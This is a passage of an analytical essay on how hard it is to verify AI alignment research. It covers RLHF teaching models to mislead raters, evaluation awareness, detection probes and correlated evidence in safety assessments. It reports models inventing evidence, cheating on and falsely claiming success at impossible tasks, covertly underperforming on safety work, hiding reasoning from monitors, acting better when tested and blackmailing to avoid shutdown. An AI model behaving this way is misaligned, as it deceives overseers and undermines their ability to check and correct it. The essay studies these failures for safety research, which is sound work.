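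The students rating programs put in at least as much effort after the model was trained with RLHF. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### How the raters went wrong

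The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its later inventions were more convincing. In one answer about the finances of academic journals, it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The model also became more consistent after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which raters easily noticed.

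Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, although those tests weren't used in training. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, while the one written after passed only 26.8%. The earlier program was divided into clear parts, so a student could find the error. The later one consisted of tangled nested loops, and students who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. Programs written after RLHF also contained fewer of the errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

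The researchers also tried a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the model had just picked up a style that earned rewards, without representing its answers as deceptive.

### A dispute about the reading task

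Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the program cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. In their check, GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened passages. The reward model was not given the passage, so it couldn't have identified a right answer. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

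The three critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read all of it, and had that model reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So cutting the passages explains much of the failure to learn, but something else in the original setup also mattered.

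Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters can't check a long source either. That fairly describes their own raters, who had three minutes for a 3,700-word passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But the paper didn't mention the limits, and a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid training a model on questions it couldn't answer.

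The programming result is harder to dismiss. The study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the rest were complete. It limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. The critics did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study on either task. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much misleading a realistic setup produces. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter, Fluri and colleagues argue that many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

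### Why hidden faults survive

Training on approval can make accepted work less reliable even while the work as a whole improves. Suppose an AI system writes 100 research drafts, of which 60 are sound, 30 have plain faults and 10 have hidden faults. A reviewer accepts all the sound drafts and catches 90% of the plain faults but only 10% of the hidden ones. He accepts 60 + 3 + 9 = 72 drafts, of which 12 are wrong.

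Now suppose training eliminates the plain faults. In the middle column below, half of those 30 drafts become sound and the other half get hidden faults instead. In the last column, all 30 become sound.

| | Before training | Half fixed, half hidden | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Drafts with plain faults | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafts with hidden faults | 10 | 25 | 10 |
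| Accepted | 72 | 97.5 | 99 |
| Accepted but wrong | 12 (17%) | 22.5 (23%) | 9 (9%) |
| Rejected | 28 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the middle column, more drafts are sound and the reviewer approves more of them, but an accepted draft is more likely to be wrong. This result depends on the share of plain faults that turn into hidden ones. If that share is h, the reviewer accepts 99 − 3h drafts, of which 9 + 27h are wrong. The error rate among accepted drafts is higher than the original 17% only if h is above 3/11, or about 27%. Below that, training on approval makes accepted work more reliable.

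When a model is trained on human approval, hiding a fault can earn almost as much reward as fixing it. Suppose raters approve 10% of drafts with an obvious fault, 90% of drafts with a hidden fault, and all sound drafts. Hiding the fault then raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points, and fixing it raises the chance by 90. If hiding is much easier, the model will probably learn to do that first.

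This also explains why cutting the passages mattered so much. A model given too little text to find the answer can't correct its mistakes, so it can gain approval only by making them more convincing. With the full passage, it could also gain approval by answering correctly. The worrying case for alignment research is a question that neither the model nor the reviewer has enough evidence to answer, such as how a new model will behave in situations nobody can safely test. A model trained on approval is then in much the same position as one given a tenth of the passage.

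Faults can be easy to hide because reviewers use shortcuts. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which could mask factual errors. Adding citations to a weak argument is easier than finding a better one.

The calculation also shows why a common measure, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, can mislead. It rises from 30% (12 of 40) before training to 90% after training in both scenarios, including the one in which accepted work became more reliable. Removing the easily caught faults is enough to raise it.

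Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the calculation, if training corrects every plain fault, this comparison shows no change, because the ten remaining faults were just as hidden before. If half of the plain faults become hidden instead, acceptance of the 25 drafts that are wrong both times rises from 42% to 90%. The rise in the experiment is therefore evidence that wrong answers became more convincing, and not only that the easily spotted ones disappeared.

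### Later results on approval and misleading answers

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language rather than missed errors. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the study counted also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which preference data push a model towards uncritical agreement, and proposes a way to reduce the effect.

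Training on people's preferences may not increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied how often models fake compliance by answering a dangerous request with something that sounds harmful but is useless. It found no significant difference between versions trained to imitate good answers and versions also trained on people's preferences. But the comparison covered only six models, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. Faking compliance also differs from defending a wrong answer.

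Laboratories may already use better safeguards than these experiments did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hard-to-check answers among the problems RLHF can cause, and describes research on using AI to help human evaluators. According to the report, these methods have been unreliable so far, and the public doesn't know how much developers use them to train the most advanced models.

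### Mistakes unlike human mistakes

Another reason Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones is that reviewers know the mistakes people tend to make, and AI systems may make different ones. For example, an agent building a test for scheming might name the file scheming_test.py. If the model being tested can see it, the name reveals the test, and the model may behave better than usual. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer may not think to check the file name.

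Subtler clues could have the same effect, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text. The weak-to-strong experiment offers some support for this, because an agent in it worked out who had written which programs.

An unfamiliar mistake can still be easy to find. Language models invent references, which few human authors do, and anyone can look a reference up. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) contrasts such errors, which students can easily verify, with flawed reasoning, which takes expertise to detect. Flawed reasoning is also common among humans. GPT-5's false proof about two constraints, for example, failed because GPT-5 reused a step from a published proof without checking that it still held, as a student might.

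An unfamiliar mistake can also be easy to prevent once someone has noticed it. For example, a short program could search every file name for words like "test" or "scheming". The concern is the mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Comparing human and AI errors would require research projects in which the true errors are known, and none of the studies here makes that comparison.

### More work than reviewers can read

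AI agents can also produce research much faster than people can check it. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, specialists could look at only a few of them in the days that followed. If the error rate and the quality of review stay the same, ten times as many papers means ten times as many accepted errors. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers under pressure to work quickly will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

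Reviewers may also trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, among which researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 judgements were wrong, experts would object to 44 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so two thirds of their objections would be false alarms. They would accept the other 866 judgements, of which 56 would be wrong.

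The experts were poor at detecting the AI's errors, but they were not simply deferring to it. They also had their own ratings, and they revised only 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Having an independent opinion may have protected them. Reviewers seldom have one when they read a 50-page report on experiments that only the agent has run.

High approval alone is weak evidence of automation bias. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), novice programmers rated 82.2% of 962 responses from an AI assistant as perfect and only five as containing a major error. They may have missed many errors, or the assistant may have been good at beginners' exercises. Determining which requires an independent check of the responses.

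The evidence that a heavy workload makes reviewers miss more errors is indirect. *EduPanel* shows that experts can miss more than half of the errors in an AI system's output, but its reported results don't compare a light workload with a heavy one. The reading experiment imitated a heavy workload with a three-minute limit but didn't test longer limits. Repeating the same review with 3, 15 and 60 minutes per question would show how many faults reviewers miss only because they are in a hurry.

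### Arguments that people cannot follow

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that aligning a superintelligence may require concepts people don't have, or rules of thumb that an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read. No person could understand an argument that relied on these, so more time would not help a reviewer confirm it or find its errors.

No current example goes that far. The tangled programs are a mild example, because students could have understood them with more effort. In one of Arcadia Impact's experiments, the agents also described their work less clearly as the run went on. Both are problems of presentation, and developers could reward clearer writing.

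Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to find out how it reached a result, but this is becoming less reliable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the safety tests of its newest model, found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than how it behaves in ordinary research.

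People don't have to follow a mathematical argument to check it, because Lean can check it for them. Outside mathematics, a laboratory could refuse to rely on arguments its researchers can't follow, which would be reasonable as long as understandable solutions exist. The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is then about whether such solutions will still exist for systems much more capable than people, and no current experiment can settle that.

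### False claims of success on impossible tasks

In the tests cited earlier, which used impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Taucher (2025), in a Lean forum post titled *System card*, quotes Anthropic's account of an older example, in which Claude Opus 4 concluded in its private notes that a theorem could not be true and then gave a superficially reasonable solution.

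Instructions make a large difference to how often models cheat. The table shows how often three Claude models cheated on impossible coding tasks. Its figures come from the technology website All Things How and *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's results.

| Model | Usual instructions | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
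| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

With no special instruction, Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6, but its rate dropped much more when it was told not to. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, though, Opus 4.6 cheated more when told not to (31.6% of the time) than with neutral instructions (24.0%).

OpenAI reports that when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to act on 48% of the time, and its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The 0% can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 29%, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still claim to have finished work that it hasn't.

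Astra also looks better on more ordinary work, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It may well behave better, but the number of flags would also fall if some misbehaviour became harder to recognise. In the calculation above, rejections fall from 28 to 2.5 when half the plain faults become hidden, and to 1 when all of them become sound. OpenAI warns in the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

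These tests show that models sometimes make false claims, but they don't measure how well reviewers detect them, because the tester knows in advance that success is impossible. To find out how many false claims would get past a reviewer, researchers would have to mix possible and impossible tasks and have someone who doesn't know which is which review the claims.

### Common faults and reviewers who learn

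An optimist can accept the whole mechanism and still expect approval to be a useful training signal. If most faults are easy to see and models can learn to fix them, the benefit of removing them far outweighs the harm from a few extra hidden faults. The corrected reading experiment supports this view, because training on a reward model that had learned only from the public's general preferences still raised accuracy by 23 points.

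Reviewers can also improve. If the reviewer in the calculation learned to catch 60% of hidden faults instead of 10%, he would accept 85 of the drafts in the middle column, and 10 of those (12%) would be wrong, compared with 17% before training. Programmers improve this way all the time, because a bad program they approved eventually crashes or gives a wrong result.

Reviewers can learn this way only if they find out which of their verdicts were wrong. A laboratory can tell them if it has an answer key, as it does for the reading questions, but no answer key exists for how a new model will behave after deployment.

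Continued training also makes what reviewers have learned less useful. Once they can recognise a fault, they stop approving it, and the model may move to faults they still miss. A developer could keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training as a check, much as Chen and colleagues used held-out benchmarks. But the students' tests were also kept out of training, and wrong programs still passed them because they were easy, like the two tests used in the reward. A separate group of reviewers would therefore need different habits, such as writing harder tests or working out the answer themselves before reading the model's.

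## Deciding what a test result says about a model's alignment

Suppose a laboratory gives a new coding agent 1,000 tasks in which it comes across a warning, such as a note not to delete a certain folder, and the agent heeds the warning in 900 of them. Calculating the 90% rate is easy. It is harder to decide how confident the laboratory should be, given this result, that the agent will heed warnings in real work and that the next model will too.

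### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Putting a model in dangerous situations and watching what it does would test its alignment directly, but could cause real harm. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback, and compares it with drug testing. Giving a drug to patients is the most informative test but may kill someone, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may produce results that don't carry over to people.

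Capabilities research faces the same trade-off, but Griffin thinks it can usually get a fairly safe answer. It is hard to tell whether a document about a company's culture is good, but the company can eventually see whether its profits rise. Similarly, a research idea may be hard to judge, but researchers can check whether the models built with it score better on benchmarks. A reader of Carlsmith's essay makes the same point with larger measures, first revenue from AI and later the world's production of chips and electricity. Griffin claims only that measuring AI's performance is safe, not that building more capable AI is safe.

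Alignment research may have no measure of success that is both safe and direct. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model. Safer measures, such as whether research looks good to human reviewers, may not track whether the research helps align models. If so, AI agents could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, and alignment could fall behind even if it is solvable. Griffin thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct.

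Carlsmith points out that problems with evaluation can also slow capabilities research, which would narrow the difference. Griffin's argument also applies mainly to irreversible failures. Today's models misbehave in ways that developers survive and learn from, so alignment researchers get direct feedback on many faults.

### Three inferences from one score

To get from the 90% to a conclusion about the next model, the laboratory has to make three inferences.

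| Inference | What it assumes | What would reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to what the model did in the test | The grader judged the model's actions correctly | Checking the actions themselves, such as the code the model wrote |
| From behaviour in the test to behaviour in use | The model behaves the same way in both | Comparing the test with records of similar situations in real use |
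| From this model to a more capable one | The next model has the same habits, and the same training still works on it | Testing the next model and watching it in use |

Even the first inference can go wrong when a person checks the transcripts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of a new Anthropic model on tasks with a tempting shortcut. The grader marked some runs as cheating, but after skimming the model's explanations, peralice suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The model's explanations gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the difference was large enough to matter.

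### Models that recognise a test

The second inference fails if a model notices that it is in a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. To see how much it can matter, suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model ignores warnings in real use. A model that heeds warnings passes the test 95% of the time. A model that ignores them passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 90% of the time if it does. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model ignores warnings in use:

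- if such a model never recognises the test: (0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 3%
- if it recognises the test 20% of the time: (0.2 × 0.26) / (0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 6%
- if it recognises the test 80% of the time: (0.2 × 0.74) / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

A pass is very reassuring in the first case but hardly changes the laboratory's original estimate of 20% in the last. The laboratory therefore needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how it behaves when it does.

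Researchers usually estimate the first number by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, published such counts from different points in the training of OpenAI's o3. During one stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

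This stretch of training came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also report that the share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started calling everything an alignment test. But it did reason more about graders and oversight on both alignment and capability tests. They suspect that such reasoning helps a model earn rewards on many tasks. If so, more training of this kind would produce more of it.

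### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured both mentions and recognition in two successive Anthropic models. When the institute asked the models after a conversation whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of conversations in which the model brought it up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

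The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may not work out that it was in a test until someone asks. Neither number measures what the model recognised while it was working.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of runs with falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between late capabilities training and release, and the share with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its reasoning about the test out of the text, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Even written reasoning is hard to count, because during training the model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts.

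Later models recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on those models, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic looks for awareness in a model's internal activity and counts a transcript only if the awareness seems to have shaped something the model did. By this measure, the figure was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know how to adjust the audit results.

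Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### What recognising a test does to behaviour

Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, and some evidence supports this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the experiment's staged situations.

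In peralice's tests, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice began the prompt with a sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results come from one task after a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

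Other studies find little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which reasoning models' statements about being tested hardly changed what they did.

A comparison with real use suggests why the results differ. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' results on an OpenAI test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test is much like the one at the start of this section and measures whether an agent respects warnings. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

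Depending on the model, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the cases from real use. But many of them guessed wrong about what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. In the latter case, it presumably ignored the warning because it mistook it for a malicious instruction planted in the files.

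Those two percentages could differ for another reason, for example because the purpose may be easier to guess in the easier tasks, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. The same effect might explain Fable 5.2's large response, since the added sentence told the model that its behaviour was being measured, although the models and tasks also differed.

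If this is right, a laboratory can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score. The error depends on what purpose a particular model infers for a particular test, and it can make the model look better or worse than it is. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the study checked the second inference directly, which few studies do, and found that it failed in a direction few people would have predicted.

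Making tests more realistic helps, but it may have to be repeated for each generation of models. OpenAI found that newer models notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses that earlier ones missed, even when the rest of the test comes from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, also from OpenAI, simulates ordinary use before a model's release, predicts how often the model will misbehave in various ways, and checks the predictions after release. Models mentioned being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a fault changed by at least half between models, the prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. This is good evidence that the method works for faults common enough to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations, but much weaker evidence that it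 works for rare and dangerous situations, which such conversations seldom contain.

### Reading recognition from a model's internals

Models may not always say when they have recognised a test, but researchers could look for the recognition inside the model. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, is hopeful about this approach in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argues that a more capable model can be better at acting aligned in a test, but not obviously better at doing so without thinking about the test.

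Heidari and colleagues tried a common way of detecting such thoughts in six freely available models:

1. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt, as a long list of numbers, and subtracted one list from the other.
3. The average difference gave a direction, with "real user" at one end and "evaluator" at the other.
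4. They scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along this direction.

At each model's best layer, the method scored a question from an honesty test higher than an ordinary user's message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A randomly chosen direction did not separate them this well. A natural interpretation is that a high score shows the model has recognised the prompt as a test.

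If the scores reflected recognition of being tested, the model's responses should have mentioned being tested more often on prompts with more test-like scores. Heidari and colleagues checked this on 1,000 honesty questions, but the correlation was below 0.19 for every model and layer. In four of the six models, a random direction gave a higher correlation. The method may have picked up another difference between benchmark questions and users' messages, such as style.

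This check can miss a model that notices a test without saying so, and the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model that visibly marks when it believes it is being tested. They trained it on documents about a fictional family of models that print a section sign in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but to keep printing the sign. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the rate at which it printed the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%, so the sign seems to reflect what the model believes.

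They tested ten detectors like those Heidari and colleagues had used, along with two newer methods, using the sign as the answer key. One of the newer methods translates the model's internal activity into the words that activity makes more likely, and the other has a copy of the model answer questions about the activity. None of the twelve consistently did better than chance.

The sign is an imperfect answer key. The model printed it on almost every question from two exam-style benchmarks but on few of the safety tests, so the study mostly shows that the detectors can't identify when a model has recognised an exam. The model also printed the sign in about 15% of ordinary conversations. But Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easier than the real one in several respects, since the model relied on obvious clues and printed a sign when it recognised a test.

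Both teams also found that pushing a model's activity along one of these directions changed its behavior. In one study the model talked more about tests, and in the other it printed the sign more or less often. A direction can therefore be useful for changing awareness even if it can't detect awareness in a particular conversation. This makes experiments like the one on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppress awareness and observe what happens, more trustworthy than a negative result from a detector.

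### From one model to a more capable one

Testing the next model directly is the best check on the third inference, but a more capable model may recognise tests that its predecessor mistook for real use. There is also more to test, because a more capable model has more ways to misbehave, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

Hubinger gives another reason to expect changes in stronger models. A language model can play many characters, and training with rewards favours the ones that do well. A weak model would be bad at playing a superintelligent AI, so training favours simpler characters, often ones that resemble AIs in fiction. Hubinger thinks much of the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from these characters and is therefore easy to spot. A stronger model could work out how a real superintelligence would behave, and training might then favour that character. If that character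 were misaligned, it would also be better at hiding its misalignment. No experiment has shown such a switch, but if it happened, years of good results from weaker models would be poor evidence about the stronger one.

New faults already appear from one model to the next. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a fault that was absent from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers noticed it in their own work, but the company's monitors mostly had not flagged it as misalignment.

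### Whether to trust the measure or the judgement

AI agents can run tests and raise scores, but someone has to decide which scores are worth raising. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work accordingly:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, for a given idea of what to aim at.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim at, how to get there and how to measure it.
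- Direct work makes a particular model more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

Designing tests is usually part of empirical research, and often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual research because an agent designing a test has no reliable signal of whether it is making progress. He expects AI systems to acquire the other skills of empirical research without special effort, since capabilities research requires largely the same ones. If he is right, laboratories may soon have many agents that can improve a score without being able to judge whether it is a good measure.

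Cotton-Barratt thinks researchers could be better at training aligned models than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, optimising the best available measure could produce a worse model than following their best judgement about how to train it. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two sets of training data. The first raises the audit score from 70 to 90, partly because it contains staged scenes that teach the model to recognise audits. The second raises the score only to 80, but all of that gain comes from better alignment. A researcher who read both sets might notice the staged scenes and choose the second, whereas an agent optimising the score would choose the first.

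The example works because the reader already knows which data set is better. A real laboratory would have only the score and the researcher's opinion, and the opinion might be wrong too. Judging how to train an aligned model is hard to supervise, so Cotton-Barratt's argument gives a reason to distrust the score but little reason to trust the researcher's opinion. He presents the situation as one that could happen, and doesn't claim that laboratories are in it now.

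Outsiders can at least check whether the tests measure what they are meant to. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### Correcting errors over time

Leike bases his optimism on several kinds of evidence that agree, on models improving in small steps, and on the chance to fix what goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on any single test being right.

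His main example is Anthropic's progress in 2025. In automated audits like those Petri performs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Fixed tests and users' impressions also suggested improvement. Anthropic also found that simple remedies worked. After it added a small amount of training data aimed at a group of faults that included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, those faults fell to nearly zero in its tests and stayed there.

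In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike also concludes that evaluation awareness had some effect on test scores, but a minor one compared with the real progress. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of tests, and removed it. If the model had been scoring well only because it recognised the tests, its scores should have got worse. Instead, it ended up both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

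This is a good argument about Opus 4.5, and the AI Security Institute's finding that the model seldom identified tests supports it. But Opus 4.6, the next model, identified them almost four times as often. Leike's conclusion could be right about Opus 4.5 and still not hold for a model released a few months later, so Anthropic would have to repeat the analysis for each model.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher who makes the case for iteration more strongly. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Wide use helps reveal faults, since millions of users put a model into situations that no tester would think of. Use inside a company can reveal them too, as it did when OpenAI's researchers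 noticed that Astra underperformed on their own safety work.

The history of the aether shows how slowly this process can work. Einstein's theory came 18 years after the Michelson–Morley experiment, whereas Anthropic took about six months to get from its May models to Opus 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the likely delay, since alignment experiments are much faster than those of nineteenth-century physics. But faster experiments would not necessarily have produced Einstein's theory sooner, because physicists already had the result and needed a new way to interpret it.

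Physicists' mistake about the aether also harmed nobody. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that mistakes about alignment will be as harmless, so their disagreement with Leike is mostly about how bad the first serious failures will be. If those failures are visible and limited, as they have been so far, developers can correct them. Leike and Ryan Greenblatt both expect correcting failures to get harder once models far surpass people. Greenblatt says in Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that point.

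For that stage, Hubinger wants laboratories to rehearse on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Researchers can check whether a test finds the fault and whether a training method removes it, so they get direct feedback without releasing anything dangerous. They would then have to judge whether a method that works on a fault they created will also work on one that arises on its own in a much more capable model.

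## Combining many findings into one safety assessment

After interpreting each test result, a laboratory has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be dangerously misaligned. The assessment can be a long risk report, a structured argument or one person's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues want it to be calibrated, so that about 2% of the models rated at a 2% risk turn out to be misaligned. If the new model will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

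Even if each result is accurate, the combined risk estimate can be far too low when the results tend to be wrong together and the laboratory combines them as if they were independent.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose a laboratory initially estimates a 20% chance that its new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers each present a different test of the model, and all ten tests return "safe". Each test returns "safe" for 90% of models that are not scheming and 45% of models that are.

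If the papers are independent, each "safe" report halves the odds that the model is scheming. The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Ten such reports divide them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 0.00024, or a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, for example that the model does not recognise the tests, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper reports "safe" 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of ten "safe" reports is then:

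- if the model is not scheming: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- if the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

Ten "safe" reports are now only about ten times as likely from a model that is not scheming as from one that is. The odds that the model is scheming fall from 0.25 to 0.025, a probability of about 2.5%, which is a hundred times the earlier figure. A laboratory that deploys models only when the risk is below 0.1% would deploy this one after the first calculation but not after the second.

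| Number of "safe" papers | Estimate if they are independent | Estimate if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.46% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.44% |

The second ten papers barely change the estimate in the right-hand column, but one more paper that didn't rely on the assumption would halve it, to about 1.2%.

Each paper taken alone is only slightly wrong, since it should lower the risk to 12.1% rather than 11.1%. A paper could account for the doubt about the assumption by stating that 49.5% of scheming models pass its test, instead of 45%. If all ten papers did this, each would be exactly right, but a laboratory that multiplied their results together would still get a risk of 0.06%, about forty times too low.

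The laboratory also gets little warning from unanimous results, since ten "safe" reports raise the chance that the assumption is false only from 10% to 12%. The final estimate of the risk of scheming depends almost entirely on the initial 10%, which none of the papers measured. If it were 1% instead, the risk would be about 0.3%, and if it were 30%, the risk would be about 7%.

### Where shared errors come from

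Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error:

- The AI agents. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they tend to misread the same result in the same way. Different models trained against the same reward model can also learn its biases.
- The human reviewers. People who trained in the same field may all find the same bad argument convincing, as physicists did with the aether.
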